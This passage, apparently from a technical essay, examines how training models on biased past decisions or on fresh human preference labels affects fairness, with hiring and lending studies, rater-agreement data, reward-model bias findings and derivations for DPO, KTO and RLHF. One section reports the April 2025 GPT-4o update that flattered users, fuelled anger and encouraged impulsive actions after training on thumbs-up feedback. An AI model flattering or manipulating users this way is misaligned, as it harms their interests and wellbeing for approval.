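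The model improves on the recruiter if q is greater than p₀ / (p₀ + p₁), which is one-third in this example. If only 35% of outsiders would pass, the threshold rises to 46%. The more a prejudice harms hiring, therefore, the less inconsistency is needed to correct it.

Cowgill's result is compatible with Theorem 3, under which a model trained on the same kind of label as his inherits bias. Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on more and less prejudiced decisions, whereas Cowgill compares a model with the recruiter it would replace. Even when his model beats the recruiter, it underrates outsiders. When q is 40%, it scores outsiders only one-third higher than insiders, though outsiders are twice as likely to pass. Cowgill proves that this bias disappears only if the recruiter had been choosing at random.

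His argument doesn't work for an approve-or-reject archive either. If the data recorded only whom the recruiter picked, the model would compare q with 1 − q and choose insiders every time, however good the outsiders were. To correct the bias, it needs data showing that the outsiders who were picked did well. The correction also works only if the disfavoured group is better than the favoured one. In the lender's archive, both groups are equally likely to repay, so the threshold for q is exactly 50%, and any prejudice keeps q below it.

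Cowgill warns that the inconsistency has to be random and unrelated to the candidates' quality. He adds that experts' decisions may make worse training data than novices' if the experts are more consistent. Prejudice about race or gender may also be too consistent for a model to unlearn, even if there is enough randomness to correct a prejudice about college majors. He also shows that a model corrects more bias in settings where it fits past decisions poorly, so a developer who selects projects by how well the model agrees with the record will tend to pick those where it corrects less bias.

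### The CV-screening experiment

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model on real applicants for software engineering jobs at a large company. The company had trained it on four years of CVs, without names or demographic details, to predict who would receive an offer. Applicants who never got an interview counted as failures.

Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 applicants and flagged about 800 who had at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. A random half of these were guaranteed an interview, and the rest went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment. Comparing the two halves shows how well flagged candidates do when human screeners would have rejected them.

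These candidates passed the interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners liked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they also wrote and deleted more code, which is a crude measure of productivity. The model increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

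The guaranteed interviews were assigned at random, so this is strong evidence that a model trained on a flawed record can find good people whom experienced screeners miss. It is weaker evidence for Cowgill's explanation. He reports that the gains came from the kinds of candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently in the past, but the March 2020 draft has no results under its heading on the role of noise. The experiment also provides no evidence about good applicants whom both the model and the screeners rejected.

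### Exploring instead of waiting for luck

A firm can also create the variation deliberately. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) treat hiring as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler has to divide money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Similarly, an employer has to choose between kinds of applicants who have done well before and kinds it knows little about.

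Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications for business and data analysis jobs at a Fortune 500 company between 2016 and 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs alone, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both learned from whether the firm hired the applicants it interviewed, and updated their estimates as new results came in.

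The supervised learning algorithm picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty by ranking applicants by the top of the plausible range for that chance. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%. The firm has interviewed thousands of people like the first, so the plausible range is 9% to 11%. It has interviewed very few like the second, so the range is 2% to 18%. The exploring algorithm picks the second applicant, and the result of the interview narrows the range for similar applicants later.

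| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms were far better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Supervised learning more than halved their share of interviews, while exploration more than doubled it. The exploring algorithm had no diversity target, and it still increased the shares of Black and Hispanic interviewees when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from it.

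The recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that wasn't in the data, so they lacked the private information that leads to bias reversal. This helps explain the supervised algorithm's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants, which may seem surprising because the algorithm learned from the results of selected applicants, as in Theorem 1.

#### Estimating interviews that never happened

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, since many of the people they chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues calculated these rates by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants whose CVs made an interview unlikely. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty people with a certain kind of CV, each person interviewed counts as twenty applicants.

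This assumes that the people interviewed were no better than similar people whom the recruiters turned down. Li and colleagues could test the assumption because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot quality that wasn't recorded in the data, the applicants whom strict recruiters picked should have done better in interviews. They did no better, which supports the assumption. Even so, the 27% figure is probably less reliable than the 32%, because the exploring algorithm favors the kinds of people recruiters seldom interviewed, and each of those few interviews has a large effect on the estimate.

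Li and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't need such estimates. They trained another model to predict which applicants the recruiters would choose, which amounts to training on decision labels. Among applicants who were interviewed, this model's scores had almost no correlation with who got hired, and the slight correlation was negative. The other two algorithms' scores predicted hiring well. A model could therefore imitate these recruiters accurately and still learn almost nothing about whom the firm would want to hire.

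However, "hired" is also a decision label, from a later stage of the process. If the interviewers were prejudiced, both algorithms learned from their prejudice, and the same applies to Cowgill's experiment. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees, and their algorithms' scores tracked these better than the imitation model's did, but they describe this evidence as only suggestive.

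### A lender that approved everyone for a month

Another way to deal with selective labels is to approve every applicant for a while. An Asian company that makes small loans, averaging about $460, did this for one month, which let it see how the people it would normally refuse behave as borrowers. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combined data from that month with records of 311,200 earlier applications, of which the company's staff had approved 44%.

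Hu and colleagues found a bias in favour of women. Staff had a lasting preference for female applicants and also believed that men were worse borrowers, though this belief weakened as they saw how individual men repaid. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of the bias by comparing approval rates for women and men who would repay. They simulated the staff's decisions with a statistical model fitted to the real ones, and trained a standard machine learning model on the repayments of approved borrowers.

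| Decisions by | Women's lead in approval rate, with the staff's biases | With both biases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (simulated) | 9.69 points | 2.48 points |
| Machine learning model | 7.49 points | 5.57 points |

The machine learning model was fairer to men than the biased staff were, even though it was trained on their decisions and nobody had adjusted it for fairness. A later version of the study, *Human-Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusion. But staff without the biases would have been fairer than the model. Removing both biases from the staff's decisions also raised the company's expected profit by about 6%. According to the later version, this was mainly because more men who would repay got loans.

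These results support the view that a model can dilute human bias, but they don't show bias reversal. Under bias reversal, the prejudice against men would have made the model more likely to approve them, and removing that prejudice from the training data would have widened the women's lead. The lead instead shrank from 7.49 points to 5.57. The simulated staff decided from recorded details and random chance, so they lacked the private information about who would repay that Theorem 1 requires.

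## The case for fresh human judgements

The loan company learned things that weren't in its archive by approving everyone for a month, and the employer did the same by guaranteeing interviews to applicants its screeners would have rejected. People who favour fresh judgements make a similar argument about training data. If old decisions are flawed, they say, a developer can pay people to judge the model's current outputs.

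Suppose a loan model writes two memos about the same application. One bases its recommendation on the applicant's income and the other on the neighbourhood. A rater can prefer the first memo, and the model then learns which reasoning is acceptable. The archive of past decisions can't contain that comparison, because neither memo existed when the loan officer made the decision. The model also wrote both memos, so nobody has to invent a rejected one for the comparison.

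A developer who collects fresh judgements decides what raters should look for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's raters were told to prefer outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They could favour a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes tasks such as loan applications. A lender could similarly tell raters to disregard postcodes, but it can't change what its loan officers considered when they made past decisions.

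Developers can also ask raters to explain new judgements, whereas a lender can't ask a loan officer who left the bank years ago. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask what this means. The rater preferred the longer one because the shorter one asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which the rater found dismissive. From the label alone, a developer might conclude that the rater liked detail. Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn such reasons into written principles for training.

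### How developers collect and check the labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early project at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and continued the conversation with the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of the two. Anthropic checked the workers' writing rather than their choices, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. In the last phase, it gave them a newly trained model about once a week so that the comparisons reflected the model's current mistakes.

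OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Its screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, with a soft cut-off of 75%. The contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. Nine outputs give 36 pairs, but these overlap so much that the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. A lender that turned 2,000 decisions into a million pairs could have the same problem with overfitting.

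More recent projects collect several opinions on each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people independently judged each pair, rating one option from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other, and justified their choice in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged code had worked as software engineers, and those who judged scientific answers had relevant degrees.

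For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They trained the raters, tested their attention and audited their written explanations, which accompany 44% of the comparisons. For each country they also built a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

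Most projects fall short of this. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

Choosing diverse raters also achieves little if the model offers them similar responses. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that values varied widely within each one. The English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of the respondents' preference scores. When a model wrote sets of four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Raters can't prefer a smaller loan if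 a loan model never suggests one, but the developer can at least ask the model for more varied suggestions.

### How often raters disagree

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37% between annotators and 23% between annotators and researchers, from the 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic projects. The original papers give different figures. The table also includes *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which raters compared summaries.

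| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Raters with each other | 72% | 28% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 77% | 23% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who labelled the training data | 73% | 27% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | A separate group of raters | 77% | 23% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Raters with researchers | 63% | 37% |

The 37% is therefore how often Anthropic's raters disagreed with its researchers, not with each other. The 23% matches how often InstructGPT's second group of raters disagreed with each other, though Xiao and colleagues may have taken the figure from the 2020 project.

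Two people choosing at random between two outputs will agree half the time, so 63% agreement is poor and 73% is not impressive. But the researchers in the summary project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which suggests that many of the comparisons were close. Their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase may be due to politeness, but it suggests that people can resolve much of their disagreement by talking.

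Developers have other ways to reduce disagreement. In the summary project, taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

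High agreement in a published dataset can be misleading. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They calculated it after keeping only the three closest judgements for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated chatbot responses, and an individual's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others, at 0.32 on a similar scale. Ratings from OpenAI's o3 model agreed better with the human average, at 0.58.

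It is hard to measure how reliable an archive is. Most files contain one decision, so a lender usually can't calculate how often its officers would have disagreed. Fresh labels have the same weakness if the developer uses one rater per comparison to save money, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's data, but a developer who doubts a label can pay for a second opinion.

### Bias that extra raters don't remove

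Collecting more labels doesn't cancel out a tendency that many raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could create such a tendency. For example, stressed raters might prefer replies that immediately validate a user's feelings.

If strained raters produce a share f of the labels, and strain raises their chance of preferring one kind of reply by δ, the overall preference for that kind rises by f · δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. A reward model that fits the new split exactly scores the favoured reply about 0.12 higher than the alternative. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the RLHF objective then multiplies the favoured reply's odds relative to the alternative by exp(0.12/0.1),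 or about 3.3.

This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any raters, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators who view violent and abusive material, not from people who rank chatbot answers. Their proposed audit has five testable predictions. The most direct is that raters favour validating replies more as they see more distressing content, but only companies hold the records needed to test it. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but it could not show that strain caused any difference.

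The same arithmetic would apply to loan officers who worked under a shared sales target, so the hypothesis is not a reason to prefer the archive.

#### Social bias in reward models

The evidence of social bias in reward models is firmer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. They used software to translate prompts and responses from a standard benchmark into this variety, then checked whether each model still scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

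All 17 models also gave higher average scores to the original mainstream English than to the machine translations into African American Language. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. Awkward machine translation may therefore explain part of the first result. The second test is also limited, because the models scored each text without a prompt.

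A single bias score can make a model look neutral because opposite tendencies partly cancel in the average. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, most of them reward models, and examined five strong ones in detail. These five generally preferred sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred stereotypical sentences about gender and occupation.

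*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it tested, and concluded that the best-performing models were also the fairest. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's larger comparison supports that conclusion only for some biases. Across 24 models, higher scores on a standard benchmark correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but not gender stereotypes (−0.37). A developer who uses a reward model to judge credit memos would need to test it directly for the biases that matter in lending.

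Raters are only one source of these biases. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) finds gender and ethnicity biases in people's choices between images and examines how they pass into reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models can also rely on superficial features of a response more heavily than the human labels justify. Other biases come from the language model that the reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that more preference data reduces the differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but that those built on Qwen still differed from both after training on 100,000 preferences. New labels therefore may not remove a bias that the model already had.

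### When OpenAI trained on users' thumbs

Users also provide fresh judgements for free. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also explained that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

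The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, the episode shows that developers add yes-or-no labels to RLHF, and it suggests a plausible way such labels can distort a model even when they are new and concern the model's own answers. Users may give a thumbs-up to answers they like but that aren't good for them.

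OpenAI's tests had the same weakness. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used the model. The results were positive. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. St George's made a similar mistake when it tested its admissions program against the panel whose decisions the program imitated.

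A lender that asked applicants to rate its model's decisions would have an extreme version of this problem. Most applicants would presumably rate approvals up and rejections down, so the model would learn to approve everyone.

Still, OpenAI caught the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The program at St George's had done all the initial screening for about four years before Collier discovered how it scored applicants.

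### Comparing the sources of labels

| | Archive of decisions | Paid raters | Users' thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since the institution has already paid for the decisions | From a cent per comparison to $90 an hour | Low |
| Volume | Sometimes millions of decisions | Usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons | Potentially very large |
| Stakes for the judge | A real loan or a real hire | Pay for the task | The user's own conversation |
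| Expertise | Professionals, some of whom met the applicant | Depends on whom the developer hires | Varies widely |
| Age | Can be decades old | New | New |
| Whose judgement | Past staff | People the developer selects | Users who choose to click |
| Can the developer ask for reasons or a second opinion? | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |

The prices for paid raters cover very different work. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports paying crowdworkers one cent per comparison and using three workers for each. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour. If a careful judgement takes five minutes, it costs between $2.30 and $7.50 at those hourly rates. Judging a million mortgage applications once would then cost $2.3 million to $7.5 million, whereas Cheng and colleagues took more than a million decisions by lenders from a public register.

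Archives also have the advantage of recording decisions by people who had more at stake. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, though they could have checked with one click. A loan officer who will have to explain a default has more reason to check an applicant's payslips. But high stakes don't prevent prejudice, and they can introduce other motives, such as meeting a lending target.

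The case for raters is strongest when the model writes something they can assess by reading it, such as an explanation of a refusal. They can tell whether the explanation is clear, agrees with the file and avoids forbidden reasons. The case is much weaker for the decision itself. A rater who reads a loan file and chooses "Approve" or "Reject" is doing the officer's job, probably with less training and without an interview. Written instructions can rule out some bad reasons for refusing a loan, but without a repayment record the rater still doesn't know whether the applicant would repay.

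## Whether training copies or widens a gap between groups

A model trained on labels that favour one group, whether they come from a lender's old decisions or from new raters, might reproduce the gap between the groups, widen it or narrow it. For the lender whose officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, we can calculate which happens under each method if we make two assumptions. The first is that training reaches the exact minimum of its loss, and the second is that the applicant's group is the only information in the files that helps predict the decisions.

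### The same archive under each method

Let q be the officers' approval rate for a group, p the trained model's probability of approving a member of that group, and p_ref the reference model's probability of doing so.

Supervised fine-tuning on the recorded decisions has an average loss of

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this loss is zero when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is true only when p = q. The model therefore approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which reproduces the gap exactly.

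DPO pairs each decision with its opposite, and its average loss is

−q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u), where u = β[logit(p) − logit(p_ref)]

This is the same expression with σ(u) in place of p, so the minimum is at σ(u) = q, or u = logit(q). Dividing by β gives

logit(p) = logit(p_ref) + logit(q)/β

In terms of odds, this is

p/(1 − p) = [p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] · [q/(1 − q)]^(1/β)

In the archive, group A's odds of approval are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With β = 0.1, DPO raises them to the tenth power, which is 57.7. If the reference model approves half of all files, the trained model approves 98% of group A and 2% of group B, whose odds are the inverse. This happens because DPO matches u to the officers' rate, and u is the change in log-odds multiplied by β. When β is 0.1, the log-odds have to change ten times as much to produce the same u as they would if β were 1.

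| β | Group A, even reference | Group B, even reference | Group A, after SFT on the archive | Group B, after SFT on the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 65% | 35% |

With an even reference model, DPO widens this lender's gap if β is below 1, copies it at exactly 1 and narrows it above 1. Developers rarely set β to 1 or higher. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1 for both DPO and RLHF.

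Switching to RLHF would not change the result. An exact reward model scores "Approve" higher by log(1.5) for group A, so the best policy again multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5^(1/β). In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other. With β = 0.1, the best policy under either method gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

### How the reference model shifts the result

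The two right-hand columns of the table describe a lender that fine-tunes on the archive before running DPO, as Google Cloud and OpenAI advise for preference data in general. The reference model already approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so the archive's odds enter the formula twice and the exponent becomes 1 + 1/β. This is greater than 1 for every β, so choosing a large β no longer keeps the gap from widening.

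If the reference model approves 80% of each group, the trained model with β = 0.5 approves 90% of group A and 64% of group B. The gap is 26 points, compared with 38 when the reference model approves 50% of each group. In both cases, group A's odds of approval are about five times group B's.

If the reference model favours a group, DPO adds that preference to the officers'. Suppose the reference model approves 50% of group A but only 30% of group B. With β = 0.5, the trained model approves 16% of group B, compared with 31% if the reference model had approved 50% of both groups. Fair records would not remove this bias. If the officers had approved half of each group, the archive's odds would be 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so DPO would leave the reference model's rates at 50% and 30%. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about RLHF, where the reference model can pass on its bias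 even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

### Why the majority label wins outright under KTO

KTO goes further, because its loss has no balancing point. Suppose every response is "Approve", marked good or bad, and both kinds of example have a weight of 1. Write s for KTO's σ term, which rises with the model's probability of approving. Group A's average loss is

0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.6 − 0.2s

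Group A's average loss falls as s rises, so the best policy approves everyone in group A. Group B's average loss is 0.4 + 0.2s, which rises with s, so the best policy refuses everyone in group B. The value of β makes no difference.

This is an instance of Theorem 4.3 in the KTO paper. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider a prompt with two possible answers and conflicting preferences between them. They prove that the best KTO policy always gives the answer the majority prefers if good and bad examples have equal weight. The best DPO policy can favour the minority's answer if the reference model favours that answer strongly enough. For group A with β = 0.5, this happens if the reference model approves fewer than 31% of its members.

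Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage of KTO, because taking the majority's answer is sensible when the disagreement is noise. They also acknowledge that majority rule conflicts with many theories of fairness, including the philosopher John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst off. In the lender's archive, the majority label for group B is a refusal that the group's repayment record can't justify, and KTO would apply it to everyone in the group.

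The model approves a group if its past approval rate is above λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), so the cut-off depends on the weights. Suppose an employer with two equally large groups of applicants hired 3% of one and 2% of the other. With equal weights, the cut-off is 50% and the best policy rejects everyone. If the employer follows the advice to balance the totals, λ_D is 39 times λ_U and the cut-off is 2.5%. The policy then accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, which widens the gap from one percentage point to 100. At the top of the recommended range, the cut-off falls to 1.7% and the policy accepts everyone, which removes the gap.

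BCO does have a balancing point, because it uses the logistic loss. At that point, the implicit rewards of "Approve" for the two groups differ by 0.81. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, group A's chance of approval is then about 3,300 times group B's.

#### Rare approvals

KTO's tendency to ignore surprising examples could hurt unusual applicants. Suppose the officers refused most of group B but usually approved its members who had a certain professional licence. A model that first learns to refuse group B in general may be slow to learn the exception for licence holders.

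This is an inference from KTO's formula that Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test. For one-word answers, the effect would usually be small. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, an approval still has 91% of the maximum weight when the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. With β = 0.5, it has 16%. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 1 for smaller models that skip SFT, so the problem is more plausible for those models.

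### What changes with real files and real training

Real files contain much more information about an applicant than just their group, and this can reverse the result. Suppose half the applicants in each group have strong files and half have weak ones, and officers approve group B 20 percentage points less often in both cases. The table shows the results of DPO with β = 0.1 and an even reference model.

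| Applicants | Officers approved | Trained model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong files | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Group A, weak files | 30% | Almost 0% |
| Group B, strong files | 70% | Almost 100% |
| Group B, weak files | 10% | Almost 0% |
| Group A overall | 60% | 50% |
| Group B overall | 40% | 50% |

The gap disappears because the officers' prejudice made approval less likely for group B without changing the majority decision for either kind of file, and a small β preserves little except the majority decision. If the officers had instead approved 65% and 55% of group A's strong and weak files, and 45% and 35% of group B's, the overall rates would still be 60% and 40%, but the trained model would approve 94% of group A and 6% of group B. A lender therefore can't predict the effect of training from the overall approval rates alone. It also needs to know how often prejudice changed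 the officers' usual decision from approval to refusal.

Each file has only one decision, so a rate of 70% can only describe a group of files that the model treats as alike. A model that memorised every file could approve the same applicants the officers approved, reproducing the approval rates of 60% and 40% on the training data. Its decisions on new applicants would depend on which old files it treated as most similar.

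Training also usually stops before it reaches the minimum. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to approve or reject, the log-odds of approval for group A start at 0 and would reach 4.05 at the minimum. The officers' approval rate corresponds to 0.41, which training passes a tenth of the way there. The model understates the gap if training stops before that point and exaggerates it if training continues.

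The gap can also widen without preference optimisation. A classifier that predicts a 60% chance of approval for group A and 40% for group B, and approves anyone above 50%, approves all of group A and none of group B. A model after SFT does the same if the lender always takes its more probable answer instead of sampling. The classifier's score still shows how divided the officers were, but a DPO model's probability of approval for group A is 98%, and the lender has to subtract the reference model's log-odds and multiply by β to recover the 60%.

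A lender that uses the probabilities only to rank applicants avoids this problem. When the reference model gives approval and rejection equal probability, DPO widens the differences between applicants but keeps their order.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a model virtually disregards the minority's preferences. Without a penalty for drift, a split of 51% to 49% is enough to cause it, because the majority's answer earns slightly more reward and the best policy always gives that answer. The KL penalty reduces this effect, but under their formula the policy reproduces people's preferences for every pair of answers only if β is 1 and the reference model assigns all answers equal probability. They argue that stopping training early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the training objective is still wrong.

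When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. A loan model that chooses between two single words would mostly avoid this length effect, but one that writes credit memos would not.

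Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a "preference matching" term, so that the policy maximises

E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so the lender's best policy approves exactly 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

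This works in theory but can fail for free text, because the entropy term rewards variety and nothing keeps the model close to sensible language. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model's text is more predictable to it. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after the new method. They therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that the reference model considers likely enough, and penalise drift from that model for the rest.

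The researchers tested this version by measuring the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. They first divided the reward by β, so the exaggeration that a small β causes did not count as an error. Divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B. The improvement comes from reducing the reference model's influence. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 for the Llama model and from 6.81 to 7.08 for OPT.

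Slocum and colleagues address that exaggeration directly. In the KL penalty, β controls both closeness to the reference model and variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own setting, α, and the best policy's odds become

[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)]^(β/α) · [q/(1 − q)]^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an even reference model gives 60% and 40%, and one fine-tuned on the archive gives 61% and 39%, so counting the archive twice does little harm.

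In Slocum and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DPO made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions a worse guide to its accuracy. Raising α reduced this problem without making the answers less accurate. But raising it too far lowered the quality of chatbot answers, and the best results came from a setting between standard DPO and α = 1. They suggest that exaggerating the majority's view can help when disagreement is random error, because it works like a vote.

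Both remedies are designed to reproduce the labels, so the lender would still approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, even though the same share of each group would have repaid.

### Experiments that measured the gap

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tested whether DPO preserves a known split of opinion. They took survey questions about global issues, had GPT-3.5 turn them into short dialogues, and built preference pairs in which the chosen answers followed a given country's distribution of opinions. They then trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B.

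During DPO training, the reward margin (the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's) rose for pairs that favoured the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling for pairs that favoured the least common one. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO handles minority preferences badly. But negative margins alone don't show that a gap has widened. At DPO's exact optimum for group A, the margin is +0.41 for every approval and −0.41 for every refusal, even at β = 1, where the model copies the officers' rates perfectly.

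Their measurements of the models' opinions are better evidence. The table gives the distance between each model's distribution of opinions and the real one, where zero is a perfect match. GDPO, the researchers' own method, trains the model to state an opinion first, giving each opinion as often as it appears in the survey, and then uses DPO to teach it to write a response that fits the opinion.

| Country and model | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
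|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States, Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan, Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa, Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO started from the SFT model each time and moved it further from the real distribution. This agrees with the formula, which predicts that SFT copies a split and that DPO with a small β distorts it. However, "minority" here means people with a less common opinion rather than a demographic group.

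Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) provide the most direct test of bias between groups in *BA-DPO*. They signed each response in a public preference dataset with a first name that suggests a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on pairs of responses, with a built-in bias towards certain names that averaged about 1.0 in log-odds. An annotator with that average bias picks the response with the favoured name in 73% of comparisons between equally good responses.

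Before training, the model signed with each kind of name equally often. After DPO, it signed with the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96, although the labels favoured that kind only 73% of the time, so training widened the gap. The formula gives 96% when β is about 0.3, and would give more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. The annotators were simulated and their votes followed the Bradley-Terry model that DPO assumes, so the experiment shows what DPO does with a shared bias but not how often real labels contain one. Ferrara and colleagues also used DPO to train on the judgements of 227 real annotators, and found that the model learned their preference for longer answers.

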